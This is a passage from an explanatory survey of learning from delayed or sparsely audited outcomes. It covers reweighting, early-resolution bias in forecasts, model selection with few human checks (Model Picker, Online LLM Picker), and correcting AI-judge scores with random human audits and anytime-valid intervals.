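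Reweighting can correct this if the learner knows which questions are easy. So far, 900 of the 5,000 easy questions (18%) and 100 of the 5,000 hard ones (2%) have resolved. Each error on an easy question should therefore count as 1/0.18, or about 5.6 errors, and each error on a hard one as 1/0.02, or 50. A has made 45 errors on easy questions and 40 on hard ones, and B has made 90 and 20. The weighted totals are 2,250 for A and 1,500 for B, which are the right totals for all 10,000 questions.

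The estimate now depends heavily on the 100 hard questions. If the two experts err independently, the difference of 750 has a standard error of about 320. The method also assumes that the resolved hard questions are typical of all hard questions. With random audits, the learner knows this because it chose the questions at random. Here it has to guess what determines which questions resolve, and its categories may miss a cause.

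*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of 24 AI models on simulated worlds, shows what weighting can and cannot correct. Its 750 mid-range questions for the strategy game FreeCiv over-represented some bands of probability. Weighting the questions by the inverse of the share selected from their band lowered the proportion of the models' excess error due to bias from 29% to 21%. But the benchmark had also split its questions into separate sets by probability, and no weighting within one set can undo that split, because the set contains none of the questions in the other.

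### Answers with no chance of arriving

If none of the hard questions had resolved, their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The learner would know only that A is right on 95% of easy questions and B on 90%. Over all questions, A's accuracy could then be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%, and B's from 45% to 95%. More easy questions would not narrow these ranges. If someone could find the answers to even 1% of the hard questions, drawn at random, weighting would work again, though each of those 50 answers would have a weight of 100.

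Questions that can resolve early with one answer but not the other are more common than whole categories of questions with missing outcomes. "Will this happen by 2035?" can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only when 2035 is over. Suppose there are 1,000 such questions with a ten-year deadline, and each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the ten years. After five years, about 100 questions have resolved, all as yes. An honest expert who said 20% for every question has an average squared error of 0.64 on these, and an alarmist who said 90% for every question has 0.01. After ten years, with all 1,000 resolved, the honest expert's average is 0.16 and the alarmist's is 0.65.

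Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect in 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Only 35 of the events had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points, enough to make well-calibrated forecasters look too cautious. Weights don't correct this, because a question with a future deadline can appear in the data only if the answer was "yes".

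Lehmann's remedy is to score only questions whose deadline has passed, even if that means ignoring outcomes already known. Scoring the US Geological Survey's 30-year earthquake forecasts of 2008 would then mean waiting until 2038. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year from the start. In the example above, the honest expert would have said 10% for the first five years, and the learner could have scored that forecast on all 1,000 questions once those years had passed.

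A learner that can't wait for an outcome may also use early signs of it, such as how much of an ebook a customer has read so far. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) shows that, under an assumption about how the sign and the outcome are related, the delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. But the learner has to learn how signs relate to outcomes from cases whose outcomes have arrived. If a kind of question never resolves, the learner can only assume that the same relationship holds for it.

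## Few human checks on language models (2020 onwards)

A company can often find out straight away whether a language model has answered a question correctly by asking a person, which it can't do for a forecast about the year 2100. But a model can write thousands of answers in the time a person needs to check one properly. A few human checks can still show which of several models to use. They can also correct the scores of an AI judge, a language model that scores every answer automatically.

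### Model Picker

In *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, Karimi, Gürel and colleagues (2020) imagine a company that has trained several classifiers on data from different periods and wants the one that works best today. Their learner, Model Picker, treats the classifiers as experts. It uses exponential weights with inverse-probability weighting and audits more often when heavily weighted classifiers disagree.

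For yes-or-no questions, let A be the share of the weight behind yes. In round t, Model Picker audits with probability

q = max(A(1 − A), η), where η = √(ln N / (2t)),

except that it never audits when all the classifiers agree. Its expected regret is at most 2√(2T ln N), even against an opponent who has fixed the outcomes in advance. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds that is about 429 errors, four times the full-feedback bound of 107. The rule that Castro and colleagues published three years later gets down to 107, but for the same weights it audits about four times as often.

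Karimi and colleagues also limit the number of audits. If at least two classifiers disagree in every round and the best one is clearly better than guessing, the expected number is at most

5√(T ln N) + 2L*.

With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and 100 errors by the best expert, this comes to about 960. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Model Picker needed the labels of 13% of the images to identify the best of 102 classifiers with 90% confidence.

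### Comparing free-form answers

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so Model Picker can suppose each label in turn is correct and work out how much that would separate the experts. A language model can phrase an answer in endless ways, so no such list exists. In Online LLM Picker, Turrin and colleagues use the models' own answers as the list. For each prompt, the learner does the following.

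1. It collects an answer from each of the N models.
2. It supposes that one of these answers is the correct one, and gives every model a loss of 1 minus the similarity between its answer and the supposed truth. It then computes the variance of the losses, counting each model in proportion to its weight. After doing this for all N answers, it keeps the largest variance, V.
3. It measures how uncertain it still is about which model is best, using H = −(sum of w ln w) / ln N, where w is a model's share of the weight. H is 1 if all shares are equal and close to 0 if one model has nearly all the weight.
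4. It audits with probability q = max(V × H, η), or never if all the answers are identical.
5. If it audits, a person supplies a reference answer, and the learner divides each model's loss by q and updates the weights. If not, it uses the answer of the model with the most weight.

Suppose three models hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the weight. The first two models' answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the third model's answer has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The variance is largest if the third model is right, because the other two then lose 0.8 each and the third loses nothing. V is then about 0.10 and H about 0.94, so their product is 9.6%. If the first model later holds 98% of the weight and the others 1% each, the same three answers give a product below 0.1%, so the floor η determines the audit rate.

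The floor doubles as the learning rate. Online LLM Picker sets it to

η = √(ln N / (t × v)),

where v is a running average of the variance of the models' losses on audited prompts. (A small constant keeps v above zero.) If the models score alike, v is small and the floor rises. With ten models and v = 0.05, it is still 21% at the thousandth prompt. The product V × H can never exceed 25%, so in a short stream the floor may matter more than the disagreement.

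Dividing by q keeps the estimated losses unbiased, as with any random audit. But the regret proof for Model Picker requires the audit probability to be at least the variance of the losses, whatever the true answer is. Multiplying by H can push the probability below that level, and the correct answer may resemble none of the models' answers. Turrin and colleagues give no bound on regret or on the number of audits, so the evidence for their method is experimental.

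### How well Online LLM Picker did

They tested it on ten datasets with more than 130 models in all, between 5 and 54 for each dataset. The tasks included reading comprehension, arithmetic, calculus, grammar correction, finance and medical calculations. Four simpler methods served as baselines:

- auditing at random;
- auditing at random among prompts on which the models clearly disagree;
- auditing more often when the pattern of disagreement does not fit the current weights;
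- auditing more often when the disagreement is spread evenly over the models.

Each method ran on 500 random streams per dataset. The table shows five of the ten datasets. The fourth column gives the share of prompts that a method had to audit before it returned the best model in all 500 runs. The last column compares regret at a fixed number of audits.

| Dataset | Models | Prompts | Audits needed: Picker, best baseline | Regret: Picker, best baseline |
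|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 5 | 5,000 | 17%, 60% | 6.0, 14.6 |
| Arithmetic | 13 | 700 | 28%, 91% | 3.7, 9.2 |
| FinQA (finance) | 22 | 500 | 47%, 72% | 3.1, 6.1 |
| Long answers | 54 | 600 | 84%, 97% | 5.4, 8.5 |
| Grammar | 5 | 2,000 | 74%, 74.5% | 2.25, 2.27 |

The headline figure, a saving of up to 71.67% of the audits, comes from the first row. Regret fell most on arithmetic, by a factor of 2.51. But on five of the ten datasets, Online LLM Picker needed more than 70% of the prompts audited before it always found the best model.

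Requiring a method to find the best model every time is a strict test, because two models may be almost equally good. When any model within 2.5% of the best score was acceptable, Online LLM Picker needed fewer audits than the best baseline on five datasets, the same number on three, and 20% and 28% more on the other two. A company that only wants to avoid a bad choice may therefore do about as well with random audits.

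Turrin and colleagues multiplied each method's audit probabilities by a factor, which they chose so that all methods averaged the same number of audits over the 500 runs. A company with one new stream would have to guess this factor. Every stream was a random draw from a fixed dataset, so the tests don't show what happens when the prompts change over time. All N models also have to answer every prompt. Comparing the answers of 54 models took only about 0.16 seconds per prompt on a laptop, but generating 54 answers to keep one could easily cost more than the audits save.

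In these tests, "correct" means similar to a reference text. On nine of the datasets the measure was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share. On the tenth it was BERTScore, which compares a language model's internal representations of the words. Such measures can give a low score to a right answer in unusual words and a high score to a fluent answer with one wrong number. On medical data, several other similarity measures gave almost the same score to every pair of answers, which made the choice of model practically random.

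If all the prompts are available at the start, the learner can choose the most informative ones to audit. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Select-LLM, which repeatedly audits the prompt on which the models that still look promising give the least similar answers. Across 23 datasets and 156 models, Select-LLM found the best model with fewer audits than every baseline, and with up to 81.8% fewer than the strongest baseline.

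### Two to five checks in a season

Some learners can check only a few outcomes. A vineyard manager needs to know how much cold the vines can stand, but measuring it takes field samples and laboratory work, so managers typically get only two to five measurements a season. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (Goebel, Solow and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction models for 17 other grape varieties as the experts. The learner predicts the weighted average of their predictions and updates the weights after each measurement.

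With so few measurements, timing matters a great deal. The best day to measure is one on which the experts with the most weight disagree strongly, but the manager must decide each morning whether to measure or wait for a better day, and cannot go back. Goebel and colleagues divide the season into as many equal periods as there are measurements, and take one measurement in each.

Old weather records help with this decision, even without any measurements of the vines. The learner runs all the experts on past seasons to see how strongly they tend to disagree at that time of year. Under one of the paper's two rules, the learner averages the past seasons' largest disagreements and measures as soon as today's disagreement exceeds 63% of that average, lowering this threshold towards zero as the period runs out. Under the other rule, the learner tries many fixed thresholds on the past seasons and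 uses the one that would have worked best.

In simulations of four crops, this often made a large difference. For nitrogen in the soil under sorghum, one of the better cases, the typical error was 2.95 without measurements and 2.37 with two evenly spaced ones. Two measurements timed by the falling threshold reduced it to 1.45, which was lower than the error with four evenly spaced ones.

On real data for eight grape varieties, the improvement was small. The average error was 1.58 without any measurements, about 1.5 with two well-timed ones, and 1.49 with five. Two evenly spaced measurements raised the error slightly, to 1.64. With a learning rate of 1 and only two outcomes, one unrepresentative day can easily shift the weight to the wrong experts.

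These audits are neither random nor weighted, so the chosen days may not represent the rest of the season. The weather, however, does not change in response to a predictable audit schedule.

### Correcting an AI judge

Often a company has only one model and wants to know how good its answers are. An AI judge can score every answer at almost no cost, but its scores may be consistently too high or too low. People can audit a few answers to measure this error and correct for it.

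Let s be 1 if the judge passes an answer and 0 if it fails it, and let y be the human verdict on the same scale. If people audit each answer with probability q, the estimated share of good answers is

average of s over all T answers + (sum of (y − s)/q over the audited answers) / T.

This is the judge's average plus an estimate of its average error. Mitra and Gopalan use the same correction, with a guessed loss in place of the judge's score. Each answer contributes s for certain and (y − s)/q with probability q, so its expected contribution is

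s + q × (y − s)/q = y.

If the audits are random with known probabilities and the judge has not learned from the human verdict on the same answer, the judge's score cancels and the estimate is unbiased, however bad the judge is.

Suppose a judge passes 8,200 of 10,000 answers, and people audit 300 of the 10,000 (3%). They find 30 answers that the judge wrongly passed and 6 that it wrongly failed. The judge therefore overcounted the good answers by 24 in the audited sample, which scales up to 800 across all 10,000. Subtracting 800 from 8,200 gives an estimate of 7,400 good answers, or 74%, instead of the judge's 82%.

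A useless judge that passes everything, used in place of this one, would have an average of 100%. If 74% of the answers are in fact good, people would find about 78 bad ones among the 300. These would count as −2,600 in total, and the estimate would again be 74%.

A good judge needs fewer audits because only its errors add uncertainty. Where s equals y, an audit does not change the estimate. Each error adds 1/q − 1 to the variance of the estimated total. In the example, about 1,200 errors give a standard error of 197 answers, or 2.0 percentage points. The table shows how many audits are needed to reduce the standard error to one percentage point for a very large collection of answers, 74% of them good.

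| Judge | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| No judge, plain average of the human verdicts | 1,924 |
| Wrong on 2% of answers | 200 |
| Wrong on 5% | 500 |
| Wrong on 12% | 1,200 |
| Passes everything, wrong on 26% | 2,600 |

The last judge is worse than none, because the formula trusts it fully before correcting it. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, use a version that also learns how far to trust the AI. It starts from the average human verdict on the audited answers and adds

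λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the audited ones),

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence. For the judge that is wrong on 12%, the best λ is about 0.77, and the number of audits falls from 1,200 to about 1,056. In a survey with 68 questions, where a language model predicted people's replies, the best λ ranged from 0 to 0.72, so the model was useless for some questions and fairly informative for others.

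### Why a fixed correction can fail

Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct every later result can go badly wrong. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows this for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. It cites an analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in short records of an agent's work, but only 18% to 48% in long ones. Because agents differ in how long their records are, a judge's error rates also differ between agents.

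Suppose a judge recognised 90% of successes and 90% of failures in the original tests. A new agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks, but its records are long and the judge recognises only half of the successes. The judge then passes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34% of the tasks. Correcting this with the old error rates gives

(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 30%,

only half the true rate. Random audits of this agent's own tasks would find that the judge missed successes on 30% of tasks and passed failures on 4%, and 34 + 30 − 4 is the correct 60%.

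In a simulation with four agents, the fixed correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never produced the correct ranking in 250 runs. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 points. Adding judges does not replace audits. When Ameur and colleagues used three judges without human verdicts, the average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' mistakes became more alike. Auditing 10% of the tasks kept the average error below 1 point.

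### Intervals that allow early stopping

An auditor who wants to check the results every day and stop as soon as they are precise enough can't rely on ordinary 95% confidence intervals. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one misses grows with the number of checks. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 tasks and recomputed the interval after each task. The ordinary intervals contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the streams.

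The remedy uses a betting argument. For any candidate value θ of the true average, define for each answer

W = s − θ + (y − s)/q if people audit it, and W = s − θ if they do not.

If θ is the true average, W is zero on average. A hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets that θ is too high. After each answer, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 − λW, where λ is the size of the bet. λ must stay below the lowest audit probability so that one bad result cannot bankrupt the gambler. If θ is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that a fair game ever turns £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the gambler reaches £20, the auditor can rule out θ. The values not yet ruled out form an interval that, with a probability of at least 95%, contains the true average at all times, so the guarantee holds whenever the auditor decides to stop.

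The test of the judge's own figure of 82% in the example uses θ = 0.82, q = 3% and λ = 0.02. An unaudited pass reduces the gambler's money by 0.4%, and an unaudited fail increases it by 1.6%. An audit that finds a wrong pass increases it by 66%, and one that finds a wrong fail reduces it by 65%. If the true average is 74%, the gambler typically reaches £20 after about 3,450 answers, about 104 of them audited by people. Nobody knows the best bet in advance, so Ameur and colleagues average over many gamblers, half betting that θ is too high and half that it is too low. Their intervals contained the true value throughout in 99.5% of the streams.

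Allowing the auditor to stop early makes the interval wider. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines such bets with a method for learning from earlier audits how best to use several judges. In its main simulation, with 10,000 items and about 2,000 audits, the interval that allows early stopping was 5.4 percentage points wide, compared with 3.4 points for an interval that the auditor may compute only once, at the end. Narrowing the first interval to 3.4 points would take roughly two and a half times as many audits, so an auditor who can commit to a fixed number in advance should do so.

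They also used the method to measure how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with people about which of two chatbot answers is better, and found that it does about 62% of the time. Narrowing the interval around this estimate to 10 percentage points took about 870 human verdicts on average, compared with 1,100 for the best rival method.

The guarantee assumes that the model stays the same, since there is no single average to estimate if the developer updates it halfway through. It also assumes that the answers are independent draws, but test tasks are often not independent. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating all 400 tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of the runs, while treating each project as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

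### Does it pay to choose which answers to audit?

So far, every answer has had the same chance of an audit. In theory, the best audit probability is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the human verdict given everything known before the audit, including the judge's score. An answer that is 50% likely to be good has σ = 0.5, and one that is 99% likely to be good has σ of about 0.1, so even the near-certain answer should be audited about a fifth as often as the uncertain one.

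If audits are uniform, the part of the variance that depends on them is (average of σ²)/q. With the best allocation it falls to (average of σ)²/q, so the gain is

(variance of σ) / q.

Suppose half the answers have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 0.1. The average of σ² is 0.13 and the square of the average is 0.09, so the best allocation saves 31% of the audits. If the two values are 0.5 and 0.3, it saves only 6%. Choosing carefully is worthwhile only if some answers are much more predictable than others and the auditor can tell which.

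Most of the measured gains are at the lower end. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, learning σ from earlier audits reduced the number of audits needed by 10.4% compared with uniform auditing, nearly as much as knowing σ exactly. Improving how the judges' predictions were combined with the audit results gave a larger reduction. When both methods audited uniformly, theirs needed 36.4% fewer audits than a standard method that uses the judges' predictions unadjusted.

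Ameur and colleagues found even less to gain over uniform auditing, which had only 1.077 times the variance of the best possible rule. Their adaptive method audits a random first wave of tasks, learns from the results and then chooses the rest. With 20,000 tasks, its variance was 1.076 times the best possible, practically the same as uniform auditing. The ratio fell to 1.018 only with half a million tasks.

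*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) found no benefit from adapting the audit rate. Sfyraki and Wang tested an existing method that sets each audit probability halfway between a uniform rate and one based on the model's uncertainty. On a post-election survey, dropping the uncertainty part and auditing every case with the same probability gave slightly narrower intervals. Three other datasets showed a similar pattern. They also studied a rule that learns the audit rate from past results but ignores the case at hand, and proved that it ends up auditing uniformly at the highest rate the budget allows.

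Auditing answers on which judges disagreed was clearly worse than uniform auditing in Gao and colleagues' simulation. Disagreement is a good guide for ranking experts, but a mistake that all the judges share changes the average as much as any other mistake. Suppose there are 10,000 answers and 300 can be audited. The judges agree on 8,000 and are wrong on 400 of those, and the final score is wrong on 600 of the 2,000 they dispute.

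| Audit rate if the judges agree | Audit rate if they disagree | Standard error, in answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 180 |
| 2.3% | 5.7% | 163 |
| 0.5% | 13% | 289 |

The second row is the best allocation. In the third, people see only about two of the 400 shared errors. Each error they see counts as 200, so the estimate depends heavily on chance.

Choosing what to audit can help more when the audits have to cover several separate tasks. Ye and colleagues consider a firm that wants an accurate average for each of many survey questions. The number of human replies to each question should be proportional to √(wA/c), where w is the question's importance, A is the variance that remains after using the AI's predictions, and c is the cost of a reply. In their survey, A ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so the question with the highest A should get about three times as many replies as the one with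 the lowest.

The firm does not know A at the start, so the learner estimates it from the replies so far, adds a margin for uncertainty, and requests the next reply on the question where one more seems most valuable for its cost. In a simulation, this matched the accuracy of dividing replies equally among the questions, with up to 22.7% fewer replies. On the real survey of more than 2,000 people, the saving was at most 4.5%. The benefit was larger in constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied, with errors up to 40% lower than under equal division.

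Uniform auditing is therefore a sensible default for measuring one model. It is simple, needs no estimate of σ, and gives no answer an unusually large weight.

### When the auditors make mistakes

All the guarantees above assume the human verdict is correct, but auditors get tired, misread answers and disagree. How much their errors matter depends on whether they are random and on what the audits are for.

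Suppose an auditor gives the wrong verdict on a yes-or-no question with probability ρ, regardless of the case and of what the experts said. An expert then appears to be wrong either because it is wrong and the auditor is right, or the other way round, so

apparent error rate = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true error rate.

If ρ is 0.2, forecasters with true error rates of 20% and 25% appear to have error rates of 32% and 35%. Their order is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. Random auditor errors shrink every gap by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. The number of audits needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

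| Auditor's error rate ρ | Gap shrinks to | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |

Regret follows the same pattern. With ten forecasters and 300 of 10,000 claims audited at random, the regret bound rises from 1,239 errors to 2,065 when ρ = 0.2. Bringing it back to 1,239 would take about 833 audits.

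Asking three people about each case and taking the majority verdict reduces a 20% error rate to 10.4%, if they err independently. The learner then needs only 1.6 times as many cases as it would with error-free verdicts, but 4.8 times as many verdicts, because each case takes three. With one verdict per case, it needs only 2.8 times as many verdicts. If the only goal is to rank experts, it is therefore better to use additional verdicts on new cases, unless new cases are expensive to obtain.

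Estimating an average is different, because random errors no longer cancel out. If 74% of answers are good and people misjudge an answer with probability ρ = 0.2, they will approve 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 64.4% of answers. The judge-plus-audit estimate converges on this wrong figure, and more audits don't correct it. Someone who knows ρ can recover the true figure, since (0.644 − 0.2)/0.6 = 74%. If ρ is unknown, second opinions are worth paying for, and taking the majority of three raises the estimate to 69%. Ye and colleagues point out that human answers vary even when the same person judges twice. Such variation does no harm in an opinion survey, because there the firm wants to know the average human answer.

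Errors that the auditors share with the judge are the most damaging. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 1,000 of the 10,000 answers because they are confident and well written, and the auditors approve 600 of them for the same reason. Audits can then reveal only the other 400, along with the 200 answers that the judge wrongly failed. The estimate becomes 8,200 − 400 + 200 = 8,000, or 80% instead of the true 74%.

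The standard error also falls, from 2.0 to 1.4 percentage points, because the auditors now contradict the judge less often, so the result looks more precise even though it is further from the truth. More auditors with the same weakness only reinforce the error. An interval that allows early stopping doesn't help either, because it estimates what the auditors would say rather than what is true. The same problem arises when the learner is choosing among models. If the auditors like a certain style, or a reference text happens to use one model's phrasing, the learner gives too much weight to the model that matches.

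To detect such errors, someone has to check the auditors another way, for instance by running the program instead of reading it. The company can apply the same estimator a second time, treating the ordinary auditors as the judge and sending a small random sample of their verdicts to a slower, more reliable check. This removes the bias, but the second sample contains very few of the missed errors. If the second check covers a tenth of the 300 audits, it will find about two of the 600 errors that the auditors missed. Each of these counts as 333 errors, which adds about 4.5 percentage points of uncertainty, almost as much as the six-point bias itself.
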